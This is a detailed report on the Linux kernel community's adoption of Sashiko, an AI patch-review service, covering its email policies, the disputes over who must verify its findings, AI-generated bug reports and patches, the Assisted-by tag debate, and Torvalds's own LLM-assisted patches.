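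Sean Christopherson, who maintains KVM for x86 processors, ran into this kind of confusion the same month. While answering what he called mostly very good feedback from Sashiko, he noticed that most recipients of the original patch couldn't see the reviews. In the thread *sashiko-bot@xxxxxxxxxx's Cc list on reviews*, he guessed that the Hyper-V list was the only one on the patch that had opted in. He worried that someone else would report the same problems. Gushchin replied that the service was following its settings and could also reply to everyone.

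Settings for a whole list are awkward when several groups share it. The KVM list, for example, serves developers working on several types of processor, who may not all want the emails. A later exchange in that thread considered using the kernel's MAINTAINERS file instead, but a small subsystem might want email when the larger one above it doesn't. One suggestion was to send email only if every level agreed, though patch authors would then get reviews for some patches and not others. Christopherson thought a complicated system was pointless because people can easily filter or ignore email.

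Christopherson (2026), in *Sashiko review email for kvm@xxxxxxxxxxxxxxx?*, asked the other KVM maintainers about enabling email reviews. He argued that Sashiko had found an "almost embarassing" number of bugs in KVM's x86 code, including some that would have been painful to debug later. The list opted in three days later. According to Christopherson (2026), *Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@*, Sashiko would email the patch author and copy the KVM list, but not everyone else on the original message.

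Opting out is less reliable than opting in. As of mid-May, Sashiko combined the email policies of all the lists that received a patch series, so if a driver patch went to one list that wanted email and one that didn't, Sashiko would still send the review. Gushchin planned to have it identify the main list and prefer that list's settings, but said this wouldn't always be possible.

### What to send when there are no findings

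If Sashiko sends no email, a maintainer can't tell whether the review found no problems or hasn't finished. Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo, who contributes to Sashiko and uses both a private copy and the public one, said he usually checks the web page to find out, but would rather have the answer in his inbox in the morning.

In May Sashiko began to announce clean reviews with a "Reviewed-by:" line, the same statement human reviewers make. Kozlowski objected angrily in *Stop false review statements* that a tool can't make a statement of opinion. Ryabitsev added that many kernel tools copy the people named in these lines on later emails about the code, so a bot's address would receive messages that no developer reads. Gushchin said he had only wanted to save maintainers from having to check the website, and paused the use of these lines. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, suggested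 an ordinary sentence with a link, which the tools would ignore, and Gushchin agreed.

Mauro Carvalho Chehab got nine replies from Sashiko to a series of 13 patches and found them too verbose. As a maintainer, he would prefer one short email listing the security problems and other major issues in the whole series.

### Running a review before posting

Christoph Hellwig, a veteran filesystem and storage developer, objected that developers shouldn't have to post a patch to a mailing list to get it reviewed. The public service reviews patches posted to the lists, so an author who relies on it has to post unfinished work publicly first. If Sashiko finds the missing unlock in the ring patch, the author must post a new version, and human reviewers may already have spent time on the first one.

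The networking developers have long had a rule against this habit. The Linux kernel's *Networking subsystem (netdev)*, the official guide for contributors, tells authors not to post patches "just to run them through the checks". The rule concerns the older automatic checks, but it is meant to limit traffic on the list, and that reason applies to AI reviews too. Authors must also wait at least 24 hours between postings, so anyone relying on the public service could get at most one review a day.

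Running Sashiko locally avoids this. A developer installs the program, gives it a key for an LLM provider and types `sashiko review` in the kernel source directory to check the latest commit. According to the Linux Foundation's guide, `sashiko review HEAD~3..HEAD` checks the last three. Neither command sends email. A company or team can also run the program as a private service with its own web page.

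The other option is to use Mason's prompts. The networking developers' instructions, NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, explain how to use them with a coding assistant. For a large or complex patch, the developer first runs a script that collects the relevant code, so the model spends fewer tokens looking for it. The model writes its findings to a text file, formatted as an email reply. When Kicinski recommended this method in April, his colleague Andrew Lunn reminded authors not to forget the more mundane tests, which they can also run locally.

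Hellwig's first objection has a technical answer, but only for people who can access and pay for a good model. For a volunteer without a budget, posting the patch may still be the cheapest way to get a review.

Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel layer that all filesystems share, also pointed out that a clean local run doesn't guarantee a clean public one, because results vary between models and between runs. If a patch has one bug and each run has a 50% chance of finding it, half of the authors whose local run is clean will still get a public report. Local runs are worth doing because they catch some bugs early, but a maintainer can't fairly treat a later finding as proof that the author didn't check.

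Hellwig also complained that Sashiko's prose is slow to read. Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, since a review of the average length Exelbierd measured would take about a minute to read. Following the argument through several functions takes much longer. A human expert might write "missing unlock" and trust the author to understand, whereas Sashiko explains each step. The explanation helps newcomers and makes a false claim easier to check, but it slows down experts who don't need it. Chehab's short summary would suit them better, perhaps with the full explanation on the website.

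### How widely kernel developers use it

In March Sashiko covered LKML and several other lists, and by May it covered about 48. More joined afterwards, since the flash-memory developers were still discussing in June and July whether to join. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), an abstract for a conference in October, describes Sashiko as "now running on many of the kernel's mailing lists".

The number of mailing lists Sashiko monitors for patches doesn't measure how many developers read its reviews. Sashiko gets patches from most of the kernel through LKML alone, because authors copy that list by default. Monitoring a subsystem's own list adds the patches that weren't sent to LKML.

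Commit messages mentioned Sashiko 140 times in the first seven weeks after the announcement, which is some evidence of use. At the rate Mitchell cited, 85,000 changes a year, Linux would accept about 11,400 changes in seven weeks, so roughly one in 80 mentioned the tool.

This almost certainly undercounts the patches that Sashiko affected. When it finds a bug in version 1 of a patch, the author normally fixes it in version 2 and explains the change in a note below a line of three dashes. Git discards that note when a maintainer applies the patch, so the final commit shows no trace of the bug. A mention is more likely when Sashiko reports an old bug that someone then fixes in a separate patch. Seven weeks is also short compared with the time a patch can take to get through review. But a mention doesn't prove that the finding was important.

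### Differences between subsystems

BPF developers were already used to getting AI reviews by email before Sashiko launched, and BPF maintainers have since asked patch authors to do more checking themselves. In a July 2026 announcement, *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, they told people who submit AI-written patches to have another LLM review them first and to ask it whether the problem needs fixing.

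In networking, people often pass the reviews on. In a discussion of the mlx5e driver, Mark Bloch observed that Kicinski had started to point out Sashiko's comments in his own reviews. Simon Horman forwarded the review of Buchwitz's Broadcom patch. A comment that a maintainer chooses to repeat carries more weight than one straight from a bot, but repeating comments takes the maintainer's time. Bloch was also bothered that the official networking documentation didn't mention Sashiko. Buchwitz's April patch, which started the confusion over the two bots, would have told contributors that they could check and answer AI feedback directly. As of Linux 7.2, the networking guide still didn't mention AI review.

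KVM developers get the emails directly but don't have to answer them unless the maintainer of their part of the code says otherwise. Christopherson told them to treat Sashiko "like any other bot" and warned that they would probably have to fix any real flaw it found.

Filesystem developers have no common practice for using the reviews. The ext4 developers were satisfied with the reviews they tried, while Hellwig and Brauner cared more about what patch authors can check before posting. In memory management, Morton raised the reviews with authors himself, which led to the dispute with Stoakes.

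Maintainers' experiences help to explain these differences. Later in the May thread, Kozlowski put Sashiko's false positives at roughly 80–90%. Guenter Roeck, who maintains the hardware-monitoring drivers, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true, and that he trusted Sashiko significantly more than human reviews. Neither had counted the findings. Each subsystem has its own email settings, which let Kozlowski turn the emails off without stopping Roeck's.

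Sasha Levin uses Sashiko for a different job, checking backports to the stable kernels. A backport is a newer change adapted to an older version of the code, and it can be wrong even if the original was right. Suppose a later fix for the ring driver adds a line that releases the lock, but in the older kernel the calling function already releases it. The backported driver would then release the lock twice. The original reviewers had no reason to look for this bug, because it doesn't exist in the code they read. A tool that can examine the older source has a fair chance of finding it.

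### Use outside the kernel

Developers of other projects can adapt the program too. Paf, who works on the Lustre parallel file system, wrote on LWN in March that he was "very excited" to have Sashiko and had contributed changes to make it fit Lustre's way of working. He thinks that connecting an LLM to a code-review system isn't especially hard, and that most of Sashiko's value is in the steps that find real bugs and check them.

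Experimental support for GitHub and GitLab should help projects that don't review patches by email. In this mode, Sashiko can choose its subsystem settings based on the names of the changed files instead of the mailing lists that received the patch. The feature is unofficial and unsupported, according to the guide. A project outside the kernel would also need its own budget for the model and its own prompts, since the existing prompts cover the kernel's rules.

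## Who should have to check Sashiko's findings?

The kernel has no general rule about who must separate Sashiko's true findings from its false ones. Maintainers decide this for their own subsystems, and in 2026 developers argued about it on at least two mailing lists. In March, the memory management developers disagreed about whether patch authors should have to answer Sashiko's reviews. In July, developers on linux-media, the list for cameras and other video hardware, disagreed about whether a person should confirm the findings before authors see them. Torvalds joined the July argument but mostly answered a different question.

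Maintainers can check a finding fastest, but they have the least time because they handle everybody's patches. Suppose Sashiko wrongly reports a use-after-free in the ring driver, on the grounds that packets might still be arriving when the driver releases the old ring. The maintainer knows that `exampledrv_stop_receive` waits for the last packet, and can dismiss the report in a minute. A first-time contributor has only one patch to worry about, but might need an hour to work this out, or might add a needless second wait to be safe.

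### Must authors answer the reviews?

In a reply to Gushchin the day after Sashiko was announced, Lorenzo Stoakes called Andrew Morton "already very keen" on the tool and linked to two emails Morton had sent on launch day.

The argument began in the discussion of an unrelated patch series posted on 19 March. According to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* (2026), Morton proposed that the subsystem's review process require patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. Other maintainers in the subsystem objected, Stoakes most of all.

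An author can respond to a comment by changing the code or by explaining why it should stay as it is. Morton's proposal would have given Sashiko's comments roughly the same standing as a human reviewer's.

Morton based his case on the replies to his emails about Sashiko's reviews, in which most authors agreed that their patches needed changes. He thought a 50% hit rate would be enough to justify the work. Asking authors is also practical because they should know the code they have just written, and each has only a few findings to check. If nobody has to answer, an author in a hurry can ignore a real bug.

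Stoakes thought that about half of the findings in memory management were noise, and that some took an expert to judge. A duty to answer all of them would therefore be hardest on newcomers. It also wouldn't relieve maintainers of all the checking. If the ring patch's author replies, "this can't happen because the receiver has stopped", somebody still has to know whether that is true, and memory management was already short of people who could tell.

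Requiring developers to answer every Sashiko finding would also remove a normal defence against bad reviewers. Developers gradually learn whose comments they can skim, and a human who was wrong half the time would soon get fewer replies, but developers would have to keep answering Sashiko however often it was wrong.

Despite his criticisms, Stoakes called Sashiko "definitely very useful as an additional tool" in his March reply to Gushchin. He said he now checked the website and was about to fix bugs it had reported in one of his own series. He only thought it was "a bit premature" to email the reviews to memory management authors before the false-positive rate came down. On 7 April he told Gushchin and Mason that LLMs were "_very good_ at this kind of thing", meaning code review and diagnosing faults, and expected them to help developers catch many more bugs sooner.

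Stoakes wanted a person to check the output. He told Ian Rogers that LLMs "can hallucinate wildly" and that, given how they work, he didn't believe this would ever change. He used them daily for tasks they were good at. An author who has to answer a review can't skip its weak parts the way an expert who chooses to read it can.

One patch author's experience gives some support to both sides. In *Neat*, a comment on LWN's article, calvinowens (2026) described a review that correctly identified an obvious mistake but also suggested some confusing solutions. calvinowens took the blame for the confusion and found that having to reject false positives was often "a productive learning exercise", but conceded that someone rushing to finish a patch could see it as purely a burden.

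A written rule might help some of those people. Corbet quoted Lyude Paul of Red Hat, who argued in the wider debate about AI in the kernel that, for many people who need their jobs, guidelines may be the only thing that lets them contribute responsibly "without repercussion from employers". Paul was discussing how people use AI tools, but the same could apply to reviews. An engineer whose manager wants a driver merged by Friday could point to the rule and take the time to check each finding properly.

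It is unclear whether memory management adopted Morton's proposal as a formal rule. Almost three weeks after the argument began, Stoakes still described the problem as "figuring out how to fit things into our workflow". The lack of a rule may have made little difference to authors. They have a strong reason to answer when Morton emails them about a Sashiko review, because he decides whether to take their patches. KVM's maintainers, by contrast, decided that authors don't normally have to answer.

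### Should a person confirm the findings first?

The July argument began with a proposal to connect Sashiko to Patchwork, a web-based tracker that collects patches from a mailing list and records the status of each. The most detailed account, in Russian, is unclestephen's *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* ("Linus Torvalds suggested that opponents of AI fork Linux or leave", 2026).

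Laurent Pinchart asked that nobody forward Sashiko's comments to patch authors until a person had checked them. He thought maintainers who wanted to use the reviews should first confirm which problems were real, so that authors wouldn't have to sort through possible false positives. This would mean more work for maintainers like Pinchart himself, whom the Linux kernel documentation's *Media Subsystem Profile* lists as the maintainer of the media controller drivers.

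He supported the request with guidance from Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that gives open-source projects legal and organisational help. Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) had announced its recommendations on using LLMs in such projects on 18 June, less than a month earlier. Linuxiac's *Software Freedom Conservancy Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Code* explains that they are best practices, not requirements.

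Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-backed Generative AI Recommendations* said that people who use an LLM to help with a contribution should spend substantial time reviewing the result before they submit it, and should understand it in depth. Conservancy feared "an unsolicited onslaught of unvetted, prompt-generated contributions", which could spoil the enjoyment that keeps volunteers involved. It also called full disclosure of how and when someone used an LLM "a moral imperative".

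Conservancy wrote this part of its guidance with people's own contributions in mind, but Pinchart's extension of it to reviews was reasonable. Sashiko's emails come openly from a bot, so they have no problem with disclosure. But although the maintainer asked for the reviews, they may be unsolicited for the patch author, and they are LLM output that nobody has vetted.

Pinchart has a better argument in the kernel's own rules, which require a developer who submits AI-written code to review it first and take responsibility for it. Under the practice he objected to, an AI-written review can go straight to an author without that check. Unlike a bad patch, which can damage the kernel, a bad review changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. But authors do act on reviews, and the less experienced ones are the most likely to act on a wrong one.

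Gushchin replied that if someone had to check every message by hand, Sashiko could hardly achieve its main aim of helping overloaded maintainers. Theodore Ts'o, who maintains ext4, has said he is excited about Sashiko partly because it reduces his workload, and a compulsory check would restore some of that work.

In an invented example, Sashiko reviews 100 patches by 100 authors and reports two findings on each. Half of the 200 findings are false, the rate Stoakes estimated for memory management. An author needs 30 minutes to deal with a finding, while a maintainer, who knows the code better, can check one in 10 minutes.

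| Who checks | Authors' time | Maintainers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check everything, and maintainers trust their answers | 100 hours | None |
| Authors check everything, and maintainers recheck the findings that authors reject | 100 hours | 17 hours |
| Maintainers check everything first and forward only the true findings | 50 hours | 33 hours |

Pinchart's method, in the last row, takes the least total time but the most time from maintainers, the people Sashiko is meant to help. Compared with the middle row, maintainers spend about 17 more hours to save authors 50, which might be worthwhile if it keeps new contributors from giving up.

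If Sashiko is more accurate, with only 10% of its findings false as Gushchin reported in May, maintainers who check everything first spend 30 more hours than in the middle row and save the authors only 10. People therefore have good reason to side with Pinchart if they believe Stoakes's figure, but good reason not to if they believe Gushchin's. Maintainers could save authors more time by also dropping true but trivial findings.

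Sashiko produces enough findings to explain Gushchin's concern. At ten minutes per finding, a maintainer would need nearly 100 hours to check the 252 memory management reviews with findings in Exelbierd's study.

### What did Torvalds settle?

Gushchin also called the position Pinchart had cited "very anti-LLM" and suggested deciding separately whether the Linux project shared it. This changed the subject from who should check a review to the project's position on AI.

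News reports differ on whose position Gushchin meant. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* attributes it to Pinchart. unclestephen reports that Gushchin was describing Conservancy's recommendations, and It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* also traces the complaint to Conservancy. The second seems more likely, since Gushchin was replying to a citation.

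"Very anti-LLM" is too strong a description of Conservancy. Conservancy supports project leaders who refuse all LLM-generated contributions, but also tells projects that they "should not shun" contributors who use these systems. At least one person who replied to the announcement mocked that sentence, apparently for being too tolerant. In *LLM-gen-AI* (2026), Conservancy promised more material to help contributors use LLMs "carefully and strategically".

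Torvalds answered Gushchin on the evening of 14 July, Pacific time. Virtualization Review's *Linus Torvalds Says Linux Kernel Is Not an Anti-AI Project* (2026) reports that he began, "Yes. And no, that's not the position of the Linux kernel". He then wrote that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects", and that anyone with a problem could "do the open-source thing and fork it. Or just walk away." Forking a project means copying its code and developing the copy separately.

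Windows Central's *The solution is not to put your head in the sand* reproduces the whole email. In it, Torvalds called AI a clearly useful tool but said it can add to maintainers' work. He wrote that nobody had to use it, but that he would "very loudly ignore" people who argued against others using it. He added that the kernel project would make decisions based on technical merit rather than fear of new tools.

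Torvalds's email settled that kernel developers may use AI tools. But Pinchart had asked maintainers to read Sashiko's output before passing it on, not to stop using it, and a person can agree with both him and Torvalds.

Torvalds touched on the original question when he wrote that the solution was to make sure that LLM tools "help maintainers instead of just causing them pain". Requiring every finding to be checked would probably fail that test, so Torvalds was closer to Gushchin on this point. However, his sentence doesn't mention patch authors, whose time Pinchart wanted to protect. According to It's FOSS, Torvalds told a conference in Mumbai the same month that checking whether a bug report was real or made up could take hours.

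Most coverage focused on Torvalds's invitation to leave. The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork* quotes Gushchin's complaint but doesn't mention Pinchart or his request. Readers could easily conclude that someone had tried to ban Sashiko and that Torvalds had stopped them.

### Is Sashiko a tool like any other?

Torvalds's comparison of AI with other tools is relevant because kernel developers already send the output of several tools to authors without a human check. In the May thread with Gushchin, Ts'o had similarly seen no difference, for reviewing patches, between Sashiko and other closed-source tools the kernel had used, such as Coverity and the Zero-day build bot. He also thought there was strong precedent for letting each subsystem decide.

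These examples don't all favour sending reviews directly to authors. If a build bot reports that a patch doesn't compile, the author can run the compiler and see the same error, so almost nobody would want a maintainer to confirm it first. Coverity's warnings need more judgement, and Sashiko's findings are more like those warnings than like a build failure.

Stoakes called LLMs tools himself but rejected what he described as Torvalds's view that they are "just tools like anything else". Later in the same exchange with Rogers, he said LLMs are a "force-multiplier" when people use them well and a source of slop when they don't. If he is right, who handles the output matters more with an LLM than with a compiler.

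### What happened on linux-media?

It is unclear whether linux-media connected Sashiko to Patchwork or adopted any rule about checking. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, listed in the kernel documentation as the maintainer of the whole media subsystem, wrote in the May thread that he wouldn't personally object to getting Sashiko's reviews. His main complaint was that he couldn't reproduce them on his own computer.

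Authors on the list were using the reviews soon after the argument. In late July, Alain Volmat posted the third version of a 13-patch series for a camera interface on STMicroelectronics chips. According to a reply from Hans in *media*, Volmat's list of changes included "Fixed most of Sashiko review points". Hans, presumably the video maintainer Hans Verkuil, asked for the output of a standard compliance test "to be certain all corner cases have been handled".

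The word "most" suggests that Volmat himself chose which findings to act on, while Pinchart wanted maintainers to make that choice first. But a single series can't show what people on the list generally do, and Volmat may have read the reviews on the public website without anyone sending them to him. Pinchart's rule could not have covered that case unless Google also closed the website.

### Can objectors fork Linux?

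Drew DeVault, an open-source developer, criticised Torvalds's email nine days later. DeVault (2026) argued in *AI in Linux* that people who don't want to use AI could previously write their patches without it, but that because of Sashiko, contributors increasingly had to deal with AI-written feedback on their work.

This is a fair objection to Torvalds's statement that nobody has to use AI. His statement is true of maintainers, who choose whether to have the reviews emailed. Someone in the May thread made the same point, writing that "No one is forcing maintainers to do this." Patch authors don't get that choice. To change the memory management code, they have to satisfy its maintainers, and Morton's proposal would have made answering Sashiko part of that.

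DeVault also called the suggestion to fork Linux disingenuous. DeVault described Linux as the world's largest software project and said it changes so quickly that a separate group couldn't find enough people, money and knowledge to maintain even a fraction of it. Kernel developers also deliberately make independent versions harder to maintain. For example, they freely change the internal interfaces that drivers use, so anyone who maintains a driver outside the official kernel has to keep repairing it.

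Companies that maintain their own versions of Linux normally keep taking new code from the official one. A fork that did this would also import every patch that Sashiko had reviewed and every patch that an LLM had helped to write. Avoiding those patches would mean doing the work that DeVault considers impossible. A fork also wouldn't help the developer who wrote the ring patch, because that developer's users run the official kernel or something based on it. Most objectors can only put up with the reviews, persuade the maintainers to change how they use them, or leave.

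DeVault's wider complaint was that Torvalds had excluded ethical arguments from a project that is already political. Torvalds chose a licence that obliges companies to share their changes when they distribute Linux, and later rejected a newer version of that licence partly on moral grounds, according to DeVault. This is a good argument that kernel developers have considered more than technical merit, but it doesn't show that they should refuse AI reviews.

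DeVault was willing to believe that Sashiko's reviews contain many good insights, but asked how much carbon dioxide and water a better review is worth, and pointed out that AI companies are making computers more expensive for the people who might run Linux on them. Sashiko's own share of these effects must be tiny. At the average token use that Gushchin reported in May, reviewing every change Linux accepts in a year would cost an outside customer roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million, which is very little by the AI industry's standards. DeVault's point about influence is harder to dismiss as small, because AI companies can cite Torvalds's support when they lobby governments, however few tokens the kernel uses.

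Torvalds doesn't seem to have replied to the essay.

### Could someone else do the checking?

Neither argument led to a general answer, but some subsystems already share the work in other ways. In networking, maintainers sometimes repeat or forward the Sashiko comments they consider valid, which is close to what Pinchart wanted. They do this by choice and only for some patches, so it takes them far less work than a compulsory check would. According to Kicinski, their multi-model reviews also remove some hallucinations before anyone has to read them.

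In his March announcement, Gushchin also raised the possibility of sending a subsystem's reviews to volunteers. A developer who wanted to learn the memory management code could check findings there before authors or maintainers saw them, and might learn as much from rejecting the false ones as calvinowens did. But the hardest findings need the experts who are already too busy. Volunteers could still remove the obviously false findings and ask a maintainer about the rest.

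A subsystem could also send critical and high-severity findings directly to authors, and have volunteers or maintainers check the less serious ones first. If Gushchin's 97% accuracy figure for critical and high-severity findings is right, a human check of those would stop only about one wrong report for every 29 correct ones it delayed. In the flash-memory discussion, Michael Walle preferred sending reviews only to maintainers. That would then apply only to the less serious findings, where a human check is most likely to save an author's time.

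## How does Sashiko fit with the kernel's response to AI-written bug reports and patches?

Kernel developers have welcomed Sashiko more readily than AI-written bug reports and patches from strangers. The main reason is that maintainers have to check what strangers send them, while patch authors do most of the checking of Sashiko's comments. Nobody seems to have measured whether the tool saves maintainers more time than it takes up.

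AI output reaches the kernel in three main forms:

| Form | What it is | Who asked for it | Who usually checks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | A claim about code already in the kernel | Nobody | The security team or a maintainer |
| Patch | New code for somebody to merge | Nobody | Reviewers and a maintainer |
| Sashiko review | Comments on somebody else's patch | Usually the subsystem's maintainers | The patch's author |

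Sashiko also finds bugs that predate the patch, so some of its comments are really bug reports. But they arrive while somebody is already working on the surrounding code.

### Why bug reports overwhelmed the security list

In his 17 May 2026 announcement of the fourth test release of Linux 7.1, Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which he blamed "enormous duplication". Many people were running the same AI tools on the same code and finding the same bugs.

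The security list is private so that a small team can prepare fixes before attackers hear about a flaw, but this also prevents reporters from seeing what others have already sent. If 20 people use the same tool on a driver with ten bugs, and each person has a 30% chance of finding each bug, together they will almost certainly find all ten. They will also send about 60 reports, about 50 of them duplicates. The tools often describe the same bug in slightly different ways, so somebody has to read each report closely to spot the duplicates.

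Willy Tarreau, who has long helped maintain the stable kernels, said in March that reports to the list had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day over two years. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* adds that most of them were correct. Better accuracy alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because a duplicate report of a real bug wastes as much time as a wrong report.

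Tarreau (2026) wrote a new section on the "responsible use of AI to find bugs" for the kernel's documentation, and Torvalds pointed to it in his announcement. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the rules, people should treat bugs they find with AI as public and send them straight to the maintainers of the code. Reports must be short and in plain text, and must include a reproducer (a way to trigger the bug) that the reporter has verified.

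Torvalds justified giving up secrecy by saying that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". This makes sense for a bug that anyone can find with a popular tool and a simple prompt, but it is less convincing for one that took an expert weeks to find with an AI tool, since attackers may not have repeated that work.

The kernel developers also had reasons unrelated to AI for using the private list less. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most bugs that reach the security team are ordinary ones whose reporters misunderstood which attacks the kernel is meant to resist. *Security bugs* also warns that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix.

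Torvalds wanted reporters to write a patch too, rather than "send a random report with no real understanding". Greg Kroah-Hartman already does this. He finds bugs using a desktop computer he calls the "Clanker T1000", then writes the fixes, takes responsibility for them and submits them publicly.

Sashiko came up three days after the complaint, when Torvalds spoke at the Open Source Summit in Minneapolis. *Open source makes bugs shallow, Linus Torvalds says AI makes them public* describes Sashiko as a tool that helps the project sort through the flood of bug reports. That description is misleading, because Sashiko reviews patches and doesn't sort reports. Torvalds's comment was about its reviews: "Sometimes the review is not great, but quite often it finds issues".

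Sashiko largely avoids the duplication that overwhelmed the security list, where dozens of strangers sent reports without knowing about each other. The public service normally reviews each version of a patch once and publishes the result. It may repeat a finding when the author posts a new version, but the author can recognise the repeat.

### More patches from more people

The number of first-time contributors rose by roughly 50% in Linux 7.0, and by Linux 7.3 it was more than twice the number in 6.16. Commits grew more slowly. Torvalds told the Minneapolis audience that the last two releases each had about 20% more commits than the project had seen for many years (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development*).

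At first Torvalds attributed the extra patches to companies hurrying to get their code into a round-numbered release, as they had with 6.0. By early May he thought the patches were "probably due to AI tooling", as quoted in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026). At the summit he was more definite, saying that AI tools had become good enough for a lot of people in the previous six months.

The timing fits this explanation, but Torvalds hasn't published a count of AI-written patches, and some of his remarks on the subject are jokes. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* counted 615 commits from 292 contributors in that test release and found no evidence in the announcement that AI had made the release so large.

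Most AI-assisted patches in the recent influx came from developers the community didn't know, according to *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets*. The same summary reports that two large sets from established, respected developers got a "rather different reception".

Maintainers can find it hard to tell how much of the work a newcomer did personally. In a March exchange with Stoakes on the memory management list, a newcomer who had sent many patches admitted that Claude had written the long commit descriptions, but promised that the bug fixes were human work and apologised for the volume. A maintainer has no easy way to check that. Reviewers also normally use the commit description to judge whether an author understands the change, and it is less useful for this if an LLM wrote it.

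### Did the kernel drop the Assisted-by tag?

In April 2026 the kernel project adopted a general policy on AI-written code. Developers may submit it if they disclose the AI's help with an "Assisted-by:" tag in the patch. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by:" line, and whoever submits the patch is responsible for all of its code, including any bugs.

Some developers had used the tag before the policy. DeVault counted just over 1,200 commits with it between September 2025 and late July 2026. Linux 7.3 alone then had more. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in that release up to its seventh test version had the tag, which is roughly 1,850. (The count leaves out commits that only merge branches.)

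In October Sasha Levin, the developer behind AUTOSEL, proposed removing the tag requirement from the documentation and checkpatch. Levin argued that many contributors had never heard of the tag and others left it out on purpose, so maintainers couldn't rely on it to know whether a patch involved AI. Kroah-Hartman, who had wanted to keep the tag, now supported dropping it.

News reports disagreed about whether Linux had already dropped the requirement. The headline of Posch's article says Linux "drops" it, but the text says only that the change "seems certain to proceed". A day later, on 16 October, Linuxiac reported that several prominent maintainers supported the patch but that it was not yet merged. It is unclear whether anyone has merged it since.

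Levin's argument is strong if many people leave out the tag. If AI helped with 40% of commits but only 10% have the tag, then a third of the untagged commits also involved AI. A maintainer who relaxed because a patch had no tag would often be wrong. Contributors who add the tag are also likely to be more careful, so it may draw attention to the patches that least need extra checking.

Laurent Pinchart, who had asked in July for people to check Sashiko's findings, replied that the project still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some contributors ignored them. If a contributor hides their use of an LLM and then can't explain the patch, a maintainer can cite those expectations when refusing further work from that contributor.

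Torvalds answered that he didn't understand "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'", and joked that perhaps developers should have to write assembly code to prove they understood their programs. He thought what mattered was whether people did their best and understood what they were doing. This doesn't really answer Pinchart, because a disclosure rule doesn't forbid anyone from using AI.

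Dropping the tag wouldn't change who is responsible for a patch. Contributors would still have to follow the kernel's separate guidance on generated content and certify that they have the right to submit the code.

### A reviewer cuts back

Lorenzo Stoakes, the memory management maintainer who had argued with Morton about Sashiko's accuracy, gave up part of his reviewing work in November 2026. He blamed the "current throughput in the kernel resulting from AI-generated series" in an email reproduced in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*. He apologised and said he wanted to make his inbox a little more manageable.

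Stoakes still maintains his own areas, although the headline makes it sound as if he has left completely. He no longer expects to review other memory management code, including some Rust code. This is a serious loss because memory management already depended on a few experts for much of its reviewing.

Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Stoakes told The Register that AI-written work used to turn up about once a week but now made up half of what he reviewed. If the number of other patches stayed the same, his reviewing load doubled. To offset that, a tool like Sashiko would have had to halve the time he spent on each patch.

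Quality was also part of the problem. Tom's Hardware quotes Stoakes as saying "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Stoakes has argued that LLMs differ from earlier tools because someone who knows very little can use one to produce and send a complete patch, while the number of maintainers stays much the same.

Stoakes was complaining about the number of patches, not about Sashiko. He found AI useful for reviewing patches, but other people's use of it gave him more than he could review.

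### Torvalds's own AI-written patches

A month before Stoakes cut back, Torvalds himself had used an LLM to write memory management code. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him as writing in November 2025 that the kernel's rules should not "treat AI as anything special at all". By September 2026 he was talking openly about using LLMs for kernel work.

On 10 October he published eight experimental patches that change how Linux reads from the page cache, the part of memory that holds recently used file data. Normally, a thread adds one to a counter before it reads a cached page, so that the kernel won't reuse the memory too soon, and subtracts one afterwards. When many threads read the same page, they compete to update its counter. The patches use RCU to let some reads skip the counter.

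Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) reports results from Torvalds's laptop. With eight threads repeatedly reading the same 16 bytes, the rate rose from about 10 million reads per second to between 30 and 33 million. With one thread, it rose only from about 8 million to nearly 9 million, as one would expect if most of the gain comes from removing competition between threads. Most programs don't read files this way, and the patches make some other reads slower.

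Torvalds wrote in the commit message that the code, the tests, the review and the first draft of the message "were done with an LLM coding assistant (Claude Code) under my direction". He ran the measurements himself. Much of the message lists unsolved problems, such as possible regressions and the downsides of waiting longer to reuse memory. He put "with-llm" in the name of the series. He had not merged it into the official kernel when Linuxiac described it on 12 October.

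Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* has a much larger figure in its headline, a 23-fold improvement in a synthetic test. This figure may come from a different benchmark or patch, and neither figure predicts how much faster an ordinary computer would run.

Four weeks later, on 8 November, Torvalds announced the second test release of Linux 7.4. He wrote that AI fixes had driven much of its content and that "we can just take it for granted" from then on. The release was large partly because it also contained work he had been too busy to include in the first one.

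In the same announcement, he passed on the good news from BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought that most other areas hadn't reached this point, but that the situation might be starting to improve. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) points out that he didn't name the AI tools or identify which fixes came from them. Stoakes announced his withdrawal within a few days of this message.

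### Are these responses consistent?

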